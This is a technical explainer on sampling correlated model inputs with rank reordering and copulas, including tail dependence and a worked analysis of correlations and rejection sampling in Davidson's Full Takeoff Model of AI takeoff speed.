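Tied values add another source of error. SAS (2021) applied the method to the engine sizes and fuel economy of 428 cars, which had only 43 and 33 distinct values respectively. The original rank correlation was −0.77 and the target was +0.6. The method still came very close to the target, but because of the ties, the rank correlation of the cars' values no longer exactly matched that of the scores.

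### Latin hypercube sampling

Small samples from an ordinary random number generator cover a distribution unevenly. If a modeller makes ten draws of the training requirement, there is a 35% chance that none falls in the lowest tenth of its distribution.

Latin hypercube sampling prevents chance from over- or under-sampling parts of an input's distribution. The modeller divides each input's distribution into n intervals of equal probability, draws one value from each interval, and shuffles the values. With 100 draws, exactly five fall in the top 5% of the distribution, whereas in ordinary random sampling the number could easily be anywhere from one to nine.

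Reordering works well with Latin hypercube sampling because it keeps every sampled value. Latin hypercube sampling divides each input's distribution into equally probable intervals and draws one value from each. Iman and Conover pointed out that if a Latin hypercube sample of normal values is multiplied by a Cholesky factor, the results no longer have one value in each interval. Their method multiplies only a separate set of scores, then reorders the sampled values to match the scores' ranks.

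Latin hypercube sampling balances each input on its own, but not combinations of inputs. If the requirement and the gap are independent, exactly ten of 100 draws have a requirement in its lowest tenth and exactly ten have a gap in its lowest tenth, but the number with both is random. The technique therefore improves estimates of an average more than estimates of the chance of a very fast takeoff, which depends on several inputs being extreme together.

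The Iman–Conover method is most valuable when each run takes a lot of computing time. Iman and Conover had in mind models with perhaps several hundred inputs and several hours of computing per run. For a takeoff model that can be run 10,000 times, plain random draws already cover each input's marginal distribution well.

### Reordering or direct copula sampling

Direct copula sampling needs each input's inverse distribution function Fᵢ⁻¹, which gives the value at any percentile, while reordering needs only a list of values. This makes reordering convenient when the values come from another simulation, a posterior distribution or several experts' forecasts.

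In *The multi-objective portfolio model for oil and gas exploration drilling projects selection*, Min, Cui and colleagues (2026) used the method to estimate the chance that a well finds oil. They calculated this chance by multiplying the probabilities of five geological conditions, such as a suitable reservoir and seal. They drew each probability independently from a posterior distribution, calculated Spearman correlations from historical data, repaired the correlation matrix and reordered the draws to match it. Positive correlations widen the distribution of a product, so independent draws could have made their estimates look too certain.

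Reordering also makes it easy to see how the correlations affect a forecast. It leaves each input's set of values unchanged, so if the modeller runs the model before and after reordering, any difference in the results comes only from how the values are paired.

However, the modeller may need to keep some values paired. For example, a bootstrap may produce trend levels with matching slopes, and reordering only the slopes to correlate them with investment growth would break those pairs. *cornode function*, the manual page for an R implementation that Regis Pouillot maintains, warns about this and describes an option that returns the new order instead of the reordered values. The modeller can then apply the order found for the slopes to both the slopes and the levels, which keeps each pair together.

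The modeller must also draw the whole sample before reordering it. Direct copula sampling lets a modeller stop after 1,000 draws, look at the results and add more one at a time, but additions to a reordered sample have to come in a new batch large enough to reorder. This makes it awkward to apply rules like Davidson's, which redrew implausible parameter sets, because a single replacement set can't be reordered on its own, whereas a copula sampler can draw another set directly.

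The draws are no longer independent of one another, because each value can appear in only one row. The usual formulas for the random error in a percentile assume independent draws, so they may not apply. A modeller can instead generate, say, ten separate samples of 1,000, reorder each one, and see how much the forecast varies between them.

Vose Software recommends rank correlation only for dependences that have a small effect on the results. If adding the correlation substantially changes the results, it advises modellers to represent the relationship more precisely. This standard is hard to meet in a takeoff model, because correlations can change the tails a lot and the data to support a more precise relationship may not exist. The advice applies equally to a Gaussian copula, since both methods describe each pair of inputs with one number.

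### Convergence, and transferring a whole copula

Iman and Conover supported their 1982 paper with simulations of a function of four variables, but did not prove that forecasts from reordered samples approach the right answer as the sample grows. *Risk aggregation with empirical margins* (Mainik, 2015) proves this for a version that takes the ranks from a random sample of the chosen copula and skips the correction for accidental correlation.

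Mainik showed that the distribution of a sum of inputs, such as an insurer's total losses, estimated from the reordered sample converges to the true one if the copula's density is bounded. With n draws, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the usual rate for Monte Carlo simulation, so halving it takes four times as many draws. This rate requires the estimated marginals to converge at least as fast, which they do for ordinary independent draws.

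The density of a Gaussian copula is unbounded unless the inputs are independent, but Mainik proved the same rate for two inputs with a positive correlation. For a negative correlation, his best bound on the error is larger by a factor of √(log n), which grows very slowly. These Gaussian results cover only two inputs, so they do not establish the rate for a takeoff model with 30.

The proof also covers any output that never falls when an input rises. Takeoff time in the distance-over-speed example qualifies if the modeller uses minus the speed as the input, which reverses the sign of the correlation. The proof would not cover a model in which faster investment growth sometimes brings AGI forward and sometimes delays it.

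Mainik could not derive the exact size of the random error in large samples, because the standard theorem does not apply to this problem. A modeller can therefore infer from his result that more draws will help, but cannot use it to calculate the width of the error bars.

Mainik also notes that reordering can transfer an entire copula to the inputs, not just its rank correlations, and credits the point to Arbenz and colleagues and to Mildenhall. The modeller draws a reference sample of n rows from any joint distribution with the desired dependence, ranks each column, and reorders the values of each input to match those ranks. If extreme values tend to occur together in the reference sample, they will also do so in the inputs. The standard algorithm uses normal scores for the reference sample, but the modeller can choose other distributions.

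### Tools that forecasters use

Peter Wildeford's *squigglepy*, which he and the research organisation Rethink Priorities support, is a Python library for probabilistic estimates. Its `correlate` function uses the Iman–Conover method with normal scores. The call `sq.correlate((a, b), 0.5)` sets a target Spearman correlation of 0.5 between two inputs. For more than two inputs, the user can supply either a correlation matrix or a single number that applies to every pair.

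After reordering, the function compares the Spearman correlations with the target and stops with an error if any differs by more than 0.05. The user can change this tolerance or turn the check off. The function does not convert the target for normal scores, so the correlations can fall short of it by more than a third of the 0.05 tolerance.

The function also rejects any input with fewer than 100 distinct values, or whose number of distinct values is less than 70% of the sample size. An input that equals zero in 15% of draws and varies continuously in the rest would normally pass, but a yes-or-no input would not. Because of the 100-value minimum, the function also can't correlate inputs in a program that generates one draw at a time.

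The examples in the documentation can mislead someone who works with FLOP counts. They use a Pearson correlation to check the result, and it is close to the target because the inputs have modest spreads. For FLOP counts, the Pearson correlation could be far below the target even if the function worked correctly.

The developer who added `correlate` chose the Iman–Conover method because it was somewhat simpler than using copulas, but acknowledged that copulas are more flexible. Given Mainik's point, the loss of flexibility comes from fixing the scores as normal, not from reordering. If the function accepted a reference sample, it could reproduce any copula the user could sample from.

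*squigglepy* is a Python library that imitates Squiggle, a language for probabilistic estimation maintained by the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute. When *squigglepy* gained its function for correlating samples, Squiggle had no equivalent. The need for one was recognised, but there was no agreement on which of several methods to recommend. The *squigglepy* developer suggested that the Iman–Conover method would be much easier to add than copulas and offered to help.

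Analytica, a commercial modelling program, has a function that reorders samples to match a matrix of rank correlations. The example in Analytica's *Correlate Dists* uses a sample of 10,000 for a gamma, a lognormal and a uniform input, with correlations of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.6. A simpler function correlates a single pair of inputs.

Analytica requires a positive definite matrix, meaning one with every eigenvalue above zero, so a matrix repaired with the nearest-correlation method does not qualify. In *squigglepy*, such a matrix can pass the initial validity check and then fail at the Cholesky step. Min and colleagues avoided this problem by raising every eigenvalue below a small positive threshold to that threshold, then rescaling the matrix to restore the 1s on its diagonal.

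## Joint extremes and the choice of copula

The Gaussian copula and the Iman–Conover method both use a single correlation for each pair of inputs, but pairs with the same correlation can have very different patterns of joint extremes.

Suppose there is a 5% chance of a funding crash that would push growth in both training spending and chip spending below any level possible without a crash. Apart from the crash, the two growth rates are unrelated. Their Spearman correlation is only 0.14, which a modeller might round to zero. Yet whenever one growth rate is in its lowest 5%, so is the other, which happens in 5% of draws. Under a Gaussian copula with the same Spearman correlation, both are in their lowest 5% in only 0.4% of draws.

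### Tail dependence

Tail dependence is the limiting probability that one input is extreme, given that another is equally extreme. Let U₁ and U₂ be the percentiles of two inputs, written as fractions, and let C be their copula. The coefficient of upper tail dependence is

λ(upper) = lim P(U₂ > q | U₁ > q) = lim (1 − 2q + C(q, q)) / (1 − q), as q approaches 1.

The numerator is the probability that both inputs exceed percentile q. The lower-tail coefficient is the limit of C(q, q)/q as q approaches 0.

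Ruppert (2011), in *Copulas*, a chapter of a finance textbook, gives the values for two common cases. Under a Gaussian copula both coefficients are zero unless the correlation is exactly 1. The t copula, which comes from the multivariate t distribution, has an extra parameter ν called the degrees of freedom. Both of its coefficients equal

λ = 2T(−√[(ν + 1)(1 − r)/(1 + r)]),

where T is the cumulative distribution function of a t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With r = 0.5 and ν = 4, the value in brackets is −1.29. T is then 0.127, so λ is about 0.25.

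The table compares the two copulas with independence. Both have r = 0.5 and therefore the same Kendall correlation, 1/3.

| | Independent | Gaussian copula | t copula, ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs in their top 5% | 0.25% | 1.22% | 1.69% |
| Both inputs in their top 1% | 0.01% | 0.13% | 0.29% |
| Second in top 5%, given that the first is | 5% | 24% | 34% |
| Second in top 1%, given that the first is | 1% | 13% | 29% |
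| Limit (tail dependence) | 0 | 0 | 25% |

A Gaussian copula still makes extreme values more likely to occur together than independence does, even though its tail-dependence coefficient is zero. A joint top-5% draw is about five times as likely as under independence, and a joint top-1% draw about thirteen times as likely. *Modeling the Joint Distribution of Box Score Statistics* (2026) fitted a Gaussian copula to points, rebounds and assists, and also found that the ratio of the joint probability to its value under independence rose with the thresholds. The probability that one input is extreme given that the other is does fall towards zero as the threshold becomes more extreme, but slowly, and it is still far from zero in a forecast table that stops at the 5th and 95th percentiles.

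The coefficient can also miss joint extremes that matter. It is zero in the funding-crash example because the two growth rates are independent of each other within the crash. Mikosch, in the sceptical discussion paper *Copulas* (2005), called the coefficient uninformative about joint extremes and pointed out that infinitely many joint distributions share any given set of pairwise values. Furman, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016), in *Tail dependence of the Gaussian copula revisited*, noted that the coefficient compares inputs only at equal percentiles, so it can underestimate tail dependence when a copula concentrates its extremes elsewhere. They proved that this underestimate doesn't occur for the Gaussian copula.

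For a forecaster, the joint probability at a stated threshold is therefore usually more useful than the limit, but estimating it takes many draws. In 10,000 draws from the Gaussian copula, about 13 would have both inputs in their top 1%, and the random error in that count is about 28%. Nagaraj, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Estimation in the Tails of Gaussian Copulas*, show how this relative error grows as the event becomes rarer. They address this with importance sampling, which draws more often from the rare region and gives each of those draws less weight.

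### The t copula

To sample from a t copula, the modeller generates correlated normal values as for a Gaussian copula, then multiplies all the values in a draw by the same random factor, √(ν/W), where W is a new chi-squared value with ν degrees of freedom for each draw. The modeller then converts the results to percentiles with the t distribution's cumulative distribution function. Occasionally the factor is large, which moves every input in that draw further from its median. Lower values of ν make large factors more common, and as ν grows the t copula approaches the Gaussian.

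A t copula might suit growth in training spending and growth in chip-research spending, if a boom or crash in AI investment would move both. This pairing and those suggested below for other copulas are judgements, not results from data.

The shared factor enlarges values in both directions, so a t copula also produces more draws in which one input is very high and the other very low. With r = 0.5 and ν = 4, the first input is in its top 5% and the second in its bottom 5% in 0.13% of draws, compared with 0.006% under the Gaussian copula. The inputs remain dependent even when r is zero, with a tail coefficient of 0.08. A modeller who wants some inputs to be independent of the rest has to leave them out of the t copula.

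The t copula uses one value of ν for every pair of inputs, which is restrictive in a model with 30. In *The t Copula and Related Copulas*, Demarta and McNeil constructed grouped and skewed versions that allow the dependence to vary more.

### Clayton, Gumbel and Frank copulas

Some copulas produce more joint extremes in one tail than in the other. The Clayton and Gumbel copulas do this, and both belong to the Archimedean family, along with the Frank copula. An Archimedean copula has the form

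C(u₁, u₂) = φ⁻¹(φ(u₁) + φ(u₂)),

where φ is a decreasing function called the generator. The three copulas are

- Clayton: C = (u₁^−θ + u₂^−θ − 1)^(−1/θ)
- Gumbel: C = exp(−[(−ln u₁)^θ + (−ln u₂)^θ]^(1/θ))
- Frank: C = −(1/θ) ln[1 + (e^(−θu₁) − 1)(e^(−θu₂) − 1)/(e^(−θ) − 1)].

The parameter θ sets the strength of the dependence. For positive dependence, the Kendall correlation is θ/(θ + 2) for Clayton and 1 − 1/θ for Gumbel, so a Kendall correlation of 1/3 corresponds to θ = 1 for Clayton and θ = 1.5 for Gumbel. Frank has no comparably simple formula, but the corresponding θ is about 3.3.

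Under the Clayton copula with θ = 1, the chance that both inputs are in their lowest 5% is 1/(20 + 20 − 1), or 2.6%. The table gives the corresponding figures for all five copulas at the same Kendall correlation.

| Copula | Both in lowest 5% | Both in highest 5% | Lower tail dependence | Upper tail dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0 | 0 |
| t, ν = 4 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
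| Clayton | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Gumbel | 0.9% | 2.2% | 0 | 0.41 |
| Frank | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0 | 0 |

The Clayton copula links low values of two inputs closely and high values only loosely. It might suit AGI training requirements and the effective FLOP gap, because a very low requirement leaves little room for a large gap between today's systems and AGI, while a high requirement is compatible with a gap of almost any size. As with the Gaussian copula, the modeller still needs a separate rule to exclude impossible combinations.

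The Gumbel copula makes extreme high values more likely to occur together than extreme low values. It might suit the times needed to solve two remaining research problems, such as handling large codebases and working without external feedback. If one takes decades because AI research has hit a fundamental obstacle, the other probably will too, but a quick solution to one may be luck that doesn't carry over to the other.

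The Frank copula links inputs mainly in the middle of their ranges. It could suit growth in hiring and growth in FLOP per dollar, for example. Both might rise with the size of the AI industry, while their extremes have separate causes, such as a change in immigration rules for hiring and a new kind of chip for FLOP per dollar.

When a copula is asymmetric, the direction in which the modeller measures each input matters. A fast takeoff needs a short distance and a high speed, so a modeller who wants these extremes to cluster can apply a Clayton copula to distance and minus speed. Reversing one input also lets the modeller use a Gumbel copula for negatively dependent inputs, which it can't represent directly.

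Archimedean copulas work best for two inputs at a time. In their standard form, as Ruppert notes, they give every pair of inputs the same rank correlation, which would be implausible for a whole takeoff model. Mikosch doubted that modellers had good reasons for choosing these copulas and thought most chose them for mathematical convenience.

### Vine copulas: many dimensions from pairs

A vine copula lets the modeller choose a different copula for each pair of inputs. With three inputs A, B and C, the modeller chooses one copula for A and B, another for B and C, and a third for how A and C are related once B is known. The joint density is the product of the three copula densities and the three marginal densities. To sample, the computer draws B, then A given B, then C given A and B.

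This structure might suit growth in revenue, chip-research spending and hiring, with revenue as B. Suppose revenue growth has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the others, and they have a correlation of −0.4 when revenue is fixed, because they compete for the same budget. If all three copulas are Gaussian, the overall correlation between the normal scores for chip research and hiring is

0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × (1 − 0.6²) = 0.10.

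A Gaussian copula with those three correlations would give the same joint distribution. The vine becomes more flexible when the modeller replaces one of its links, for example with a t copula between revenue and chip research so that the two crash together.

With Gaussian links, any correlations between −1 and 1 in a vine are valid together, so the modeller never has to repair a correlation matrix. Estimating the correlations is difficult, though, because thirty inputs need 435 pair copulas, of which 29 link two inputs directly and 406 are conditional on at least one other input. Experts in the study by Morales-Nápoles and colleagues made large errors when judging conditional correlations, and here they would also have to choose the shape of each dependence. Modellers usually assume that each conditional copula keeps the same shape whatever the values of the inputs it is conditional on. They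 can also treat most of the conditional pairs as independent. If they do this for all 406, the vine becomes a dependence tree with a free choice of copula for each link.

### Mixtures of regimes

Some dependences arise because forecasters are unsure which of several worlds they are in. For example, current AI methods may be enough to reach AGI, or AGI may require a new approach. The modeller can represent this with a latent driver that has two values, first drawing which case is true and then drawing the inputs from marginals and correlations specific to that case.

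As an illustration, suppose there is a 60% chance that current methods suffice. The inputs are independent within each regime and have these means and standard deviations:

| | Current methods suffice (60%) | New methods needed (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base-10 logarithm of training requirement | 33 ± 2 | 39 ± 3 |
| Effective FLOP gap (OOMs) | 3 ± 1 | 5 ± 1.5 |

Across all draws, the gap and the logarithm of the requirement have a Pearson correlation of 0.48, entirely because both are higher in the second regime. Also setting the correlation within each regime to 0.48 would double-count this effect and raise the overall correlation to 0.72.

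A single Gaussian copula could match the overall correlation, but it doesn't include the regime as a variable, so a forecaster who learned which regime is true couldn't use the copula to update. The correlation can also differ between regimes. Faster growth in spending might reliably bring faster software progress if current methods suffice, but the two might be nearly unrelated if researchers lack a key idea.

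Each regime needs its own judgements, so it makes sense to use separate distributions only for the inputs that the regime affects. A modeller who uses Iman–Conover should also reorder each regime's draws separately, because reordering the combined sample would move values between regimes.

### Relations that rise and then fall

Rank correlation can miss a relation that changes direction. For example, software progress across the industry might be fastest when the leading developer has a moderate share of the world's AI compute. If that share were very small, no developer could run large experiments, and if it were very large, there would be little competition.

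Suppose the leading developer's share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and progress is highest when the share is one half and falls symmetrically on either side. The share then determines progress, but the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations between them are all zero. A Gaussian copula fitted to a correlation of zero would treat them as independent. If the share were usually below one half, the correlation would be positive, and the copula would wrongly imply that progress tends to keep rising as the share increases above one half.

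None of the named copulas above fits this relation either. The simplest solution is to draw the share first, then calculate progress from it using an equation with a random term. A modeller who needs to keep a particular marginal for progress can use the results as a reference sample for reordering.

### Credit models before 2008

The best-known dispute over a Gaussian copula concerns its use in credit markets before the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Banks pooled mortgages and other loans and sold claims on the payments. The safest claims, called the senior tranche, typically lost money only if more than 20% of the pool defaulted, so their value depended on the chance of many loans defaulting together. David Li introduced a model that used a Gaussian copula to estimate this chance, and journalists later called his model the formula that "killed Wall Street".

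Donnelly and Embrechts (2010), in *The Devil is in the Tails*, agreed that the model was too simple and failed to capture the main features of joint default. But they rejected the claims that it caused the crisis and that few people had noticed its flaws. They put more weight on how banks used it and on incentives. Banks that sold on their loans had less reason to check borrowers, so lending standards fell and the risk of default rose. They also quoted the mathematician L.C.G. Rogers, who objected that banks had told their analysts to fit models to market prices. If the prices were wrong, the models reproduced the error and made it look scientific.

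A simple calculation supports both sides. Bad inputs could have ruined the estimate under any formula, but the choice of formula mattered about as much. Suppose a very large pool of identical loans, each with a 5% chance of default, has a correlation of 0.1 between every pair. Under a Gaussian copula, the chance that more than 20% default is 0.4%. Raising the default probability to 10% increases this to 6.3%, and raising the correlation to 0.3 instead increases it to 4.3%. Switching to a t copula with four degrees of freedom, with the original inputs, gives 5.4%.

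AI forecasters can repeat the mistake Rogers described. If a modeller adjusts the correlations until the model reproduces other people's published timelines, the model's agreement with those timelines is no evidence that either is right.

### Choosing when no data can identify the tail

There are rarely enough data to tell which copula is right. In 1,000 independent observations, a Gaussian copula with r = 0.5 would produce about 12 joint top-5% values and the t copula about 17, but either count would typically vary by 3 or 4 by chance. With sixteen annual observations, the expected numbers are 0.2 and 0.3. Fitting a model that assumes tail dependence can also mislead. *Exceedance-based nonlinear regression of tail dependence* (2018) shows that fitting such an extreme-value model to data from a Gaussian copula, which has none, will still produce an estimate above zero, because the data are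 dependent at any threshold a finite sample can reach.

The choice of copula therefore rests on judgement, and there is a good case for starting with the Gaussian. Experts can supply the one number it needs for each pair of inputs. At the 5% level, the choice between the Gaussian and t copulas also has less effect than the usual error of about 0.25 in judging a correlation. A Gaussian copula with r = 0.64 gives the same chance of a joint top-5% draw as a t copula with r = 0.5 and ν = 4, and raising r from 0.5 to 0.64 changes the Spearman correlation by only about 0.14.

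The earlier distance-over-speed example shows how much the choice might matter to a forecast. The table gives the chance of a takeoff in under a year for different values of r between distance and speed, with the marginals unchanged.

| r | Gaussian copula | t copula, ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| 0 | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| +0.5 | 0.12% | 0.41% |

Changing the correlation affects the probability much more than changing the copula, so a modeller with limited time should work on the sign and size of the correlation first. The copula matters most in the bottom row, where a fast takeoff requires the inputs to move against their usual relation. There the t copula more than triples the probability.

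The argument for simplicity is weaker when the modeller knows of a specific mechanism that would make inputs extreme together, such as the funding crash at the start of this section. In that example, a Gaussian copula understates the chance of a joint collapse by a factor of about eleven. A separate regime with a stated probability represents the crash better than a t copula would, and other forecasters can dispute that probability more easily than a value for the degrees of freedom.

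## A worked case: correlated inputs in the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson ran his Full Takeoff Model on 10,000 draws of correlated inputs, choosing the correlations by judgement. Davidson (2023) announced a draft of the work in January 2023 in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, and a summary of the results followed in June.

### The inputs and their ranges

The model takes an AGI training requirement, an effective FLOP gap, and a set of inputs that determine how fast effective compute grows. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* traces this design to Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" framework for AI timelines (Bio Anchors) and to economists' models of automation.

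Four of the inputs are growth rates for investment. They change at "wake-up", when AI can automate enough of the economy for investors to notice. Davidson's best guess is that, after wake-up, the share of the world's computing used for the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a ceiling. He expects world spending to grow by about 22% a year on computing, 17% on hardware research and 25% on software research. Other inputs determine how much progress research produces. Each doubling of cumulative research spending gives about five doublings of FLOP per dollar for hardware, but only 1.25 doublings of efficiency for software. When he varied the inputs one at a time, the training requirement and the gap had the largest effects on takeoff speed.

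Davidson gave each input a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value, meaning one that makes takeoff faster. According to a footnote in Open Philanthropy's copy of the report, each input's marginal distribution puts half of the probability between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. Within each half the distribution is log-uniform, so every order of magnitude is equally likely.

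If 1, 4 and 8 OOMs are the gap's minimum, median and maximum, its 5th percentile is 1.3 and its 95th is 7.6. However, Epoch AI's public code repository, *Full Takeoff Model*, describes the three values as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, in which case one draw in ten would fall outside the range of 1 to 8. Someone rebuilding the model should check which version the code implements. They should also check when wake-up happens, because the report's main text puts it at 6% of tasks and a footnote puts it at 3%.

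The training requirement has a different marginal distribution, adapted from Bio Anchors. That framework forecasts "transformative AI", which Davidson considered a lower bar than AGI, so he raised the requirements by one order of magnitude. He also cut the probability that AGI needs more computation than evolution used, from 10% to 4%. The resulting median is about 10^36 FLOP.

### The correlations Davidson specified

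Davidson considered three correlations the most important.

| Inputs | Strength | Values that tend to occur together | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of investment in different areas of AI | Strong | Fast growth in one area, fast growth in others | If spending on software research grows quickly, he expects the same of hardware research |
| AGI training requirement and effective FLOP gap | Medium | High requirement, wide gap | AGI may need a costly kind of training that 20% automation does not |
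| AGI training requirement and growth of investment | Medium | Low requirement, fast growth | Spending starts from a lower base, so it is easier to increase quickly |

His example of compute-intensive training is "long-horizon" training, in which an AI system spends up to months on each data point instead of seconds. Moving from ten-second to one-month data points raises the compute needed by about 5 OOMs. If AGI needs this kind of training and 20% automation doesn't, both the compute required for AGI and the gap between the two requirements are large.

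Davidson recorded the full matrix in a spreadsheet linked from the report. According to Epoch AI's instructions, users change the correlations by editing a sheet of rank correlations between "buckets", or groups of inputs. The instructions don't include the method for turning the matrix into draws. A Gaussian copula or rank reordering could do it.

All three correlations make aggressive values tend to occur with other aggressive values, and conservative with conservative. A low requirement tends to come with a narrow gap, which shortens the distance, and with fast investment growth, which raises the speed. Distance and speed are therefore negatively correlated, which lengthens both tails of the takeoff forecast. The signs are easy to get wrong when copying the matrix, because they depend on how the modeller ranks the inputs. The requirement and investment growth are negatively correlated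 if ranked by size, but positively correlated if ranked from conservative to aggressive.

In another footnote in Open Philanthropy's copy, Davidson wrote that he thought he had overestimated the correlations, which made the tails too extreme. He added that his marginal distributions have the opposite effect, because no input can fall outside its range.

These errors may not cancel. Suppose the logarithms of the four investment growth rates are uniformly distributed, with a correlation of 0.8 between every pair. Lowering the correlation to 0.5 reduces the standard deviation of their sum by 14%. Replacing each uniform distribution with a normal distribution that has 5% of its probability beyond each end of the range increases the standard deviation by only 5%. So the correlation is the larger concern for most of the forecast. The fixed ranges matter more for the most extreme results, because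 they limit the sum to between the total of the four minimums and the total of the four maximums, whatever the correlation.

A modeller who copied only the three correlations in the table would also introduce a dependence by accident. Suppose "medium" means 0.5, so that the requirement has a correlation of 0.5 with the gap and −0.5 with investment growth, and the modeller leaves the correlation between the gap and investment growth at zero. For normal variables, the correlation between the gap and investment growth at a fixed requirement is then

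(0 − 0.5 × (−0.5)) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.33.

Among draws with the same requirement, wider gaps would come with faster investment, and none of Davidson's reasons supports this. Setting the correlation between gap and investment to −0.25, the product of the other two correlations, would remove the effect.

The correlation between the requirement and investment growth also needs checking for double counting. The model's equations already let developers grow training runs for longer when AGI is easy, because they start further below the ceiling on their share of the world's computing. Davidson's correlation is a separate mechanism, since it affects how fast spending grows rather than how long fast growth can last. But evidence that small industries can expand quickly could easily influence a modeller's choice of both the correlation and the ceiling.

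### Redrawing impossible combinations

Some combinations of inputs imply that AI could already do far more than it can. To detect them, the model needs a training requirement for every level of automation. According to the full *Takeoff speeds report*, the model derives these from the requirement for AGI and the gap between 20% and 100% automation. Going from about 1% of tasks to 20% takes half as many OOMs as that gap, so the requirement for 1% automation is 1.5 gaps below the requirement for AGI. With AGI at 10^36 FLOP and a gap of 4 OOMs, 20% automation requires 10^32 FLOP and 1% requires 10^30.

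The largest training run Davidson cited used about 10^24.5 FLOP. If that run was not enough for 1% automation, then

1.5 × gap < log₁₀(AGI requirement) − 24.5.

For a requirement of 10^36, the gap has to be below 7.7 OOMs. This bound probably explains Davidson's limit of 7.5 for that case, since subtracting today's run from the requirement would allow a gap of 11.5.

Davidson chose the half-gap assumption partly for convenience. His best guess was that the step from 1% to 20% is at least as large as the step from 20% to 100%, but assuming this would have ruled out many more combinations. His example in the *Takeoff speeds report* is a requirement of 10^30 FLOP with a gap of 4 orders of magnitude between 20% and 100%. If the two steps were equal, 1% automation would need only 10^22 FLOP, far less than developers had already used. Under the half-gap assumption it needs 10^24 FLOP, which is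 still slightly less than they had used.

When a draw broke either of Davidson's limits, 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development, he kept its training requirement and redrew the other inputs until the set met both limits. As a footnote in Open Philanthropy's copy explains, Bio Anchors had already lowered the probability of small requirements because AI did not seem close to transformative. Redrawing the requirement would have counted that evidence twice.

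This step's effect is easiest to see when the inputs start out independent. The table uses the marginals from the earlier copula example (medians of 10^36 FLOP and 4 OOMs), with only the 1% limit applied.

| AGI training requirement (FLOP) | Largest permitted gap (OOMs) | Gaps rejected at first draw | Median gap after redrawing (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 3.7 | 56% | 2.3 |
| 10^33 | 5.7 | 29% | 3.1 |
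| 10^36 | 7.7 | 4% | 3.9 |
| 10^39 | No effective limit | 0% | 4.0 |

Across all requirements, the rule rejects about 12% of first draws and lowers the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.5. It also creates a correlation of about 0.27 between the gap and the logarithm of the requirement, although the modeller drew them independently. If the modeller had redrawn the requirement too, the median requirement would have risen by about half an OOM.

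With a Spearman correlation of 0.5 specified in advance, the rule rejects only 4% or 5% of first draws, and the median gap falls to about 3.8. In Davidson's simulation the median gap fell further, from 4 to 3.3. His marginals differ from those in this example, and his limit on research automation removes more draws.

Rejection can also create dependence between inputs that have no direct connection. One of Davidson's inputs is how much easier it is to automate AI research than the rest of the economy. At a given training requirement, a wide gap and very easy research automation both make it more likely that AI could already do 5% of research. Draws with both are rejected most often, so in the remaining draws a wide gap tends to come with research that is harder to automate. The correlations in the final sample therefore differ from those in the spreadsheet, and a modeller should report both.

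Anyone copying this procedure must draw the replacement values from the distribution of the other inputs conditional on the requirement that was kept, because drawing them from their marginals would erase the specified correlations. In a Gaussian copula, this means holding the requirement's normal value fixed and drawing the others conditional on it. The program also needs a stopping rule. In the example above, no gap of 1 OOM or more is possible when the requirement is below 10^26 FLOP, so the program would keep redrawing forever.

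### Results with high and low training requirements

Davidson reported two simulations. The first used the adapted Bio Anchors distribution. Epoch AI describes the second as the same analysis with a more aggressive distribution for the training requirement. That distribution had a median of about 10^31 FLOP.

| Percentile | Full automation, median requirement 10^36 | Full automation, median requirement 10^31 | Takeoff in years, 10^36 | Takeoff in years, 10^31 |
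|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2025.7 | 2024.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 2029.6 | 2027.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 2032.7 | 2028.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 2043.3 | 2033.7 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 2070.3 | 2044.1 | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 2054.9 | 12.5 | 6.1 |
| 99% | 2100 or later | 2100 or later | 28 | 20 |

Lowering the median requirement by 5 OOMs brings the median date of full automation forward by almost ten years and shortens the median takeoff by about 40%.

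The specified rank correlations probably explain little of the faster takeoff. They link a draw's rank among the requirements to its rank among the gaps, so lowering every requirement by 5 OOMs leaves the ranks, the sampled gaps and the growth rates unchanged. Takeoff becomes faster because the rejection rule removes more of the wide gaps and because the model's equations speed up the crossing. In the simplified example, lowering the mean requirement to 10^31 reduces the median gap to about 2.4 OOMs through the rejection rule alone. This median excludes the few draws for which no gap is possible.

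A forecaster who accepts Davidson's reason for correlating the requirement with the gap may also want to revise the gap's marginal distribution. If AGI turns out not to need an expensive kind of training, the whole range for the gap should probably be lower. Setting a rank correlation doesn't change the marginal, so the forecaster has to make that revision separately.

Rejection alone shortened the median takeoff in the main simulation from about 5 years to about 4. The further drop to about 3 comes from draws in which AI research is easier to automate than the general economy. In those draws, AI has already taken over much of AI research by the time it can do 20% of all cognitive tasks. When Davidson instead measured takeoff from 20% to 100% of research tasks, the median was 4.3 years.

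Takeoffs of less than a year mostly occur when the gap is small and developers have plenty of room to increase the share of the world's computing they use for their largest training run. Davidson estimated in 2023 that this share could grow by 3 to 4 orders of magnitude, but that by 2030 it would have room to grow by only 1 or 2. Takeoff is even shorter if AI research is already substantially automated before it begins.

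About 11% of the main simulation's runs are missing from the takeoff figures, and most of these are probably slow takeoffs. If all of them took longer than the reported median of 2.9 years, the median for the whole sample would be about 3.5 years. Fewer runs miss the 2100 cutoff when requirements are low, so the table omits part of the true difference between the two simulations.

Davidson then adjusted the results by eye. His final estimates kept a median of 3 years but widened the range, with a 10% chance of less than 0.3 years and a 10% chance of more than 20. He did this even though he thought his correlations had already made the tails too extreme. He raised the chance of a takeoff in under a year by about ten percentage points, mainly because AI progress might be discontinuous, and he made takeoff about 30% longer in general because the model leaves out delays in developing and deploying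 AI.

### Does a slower takeoff mean earlier AGI?

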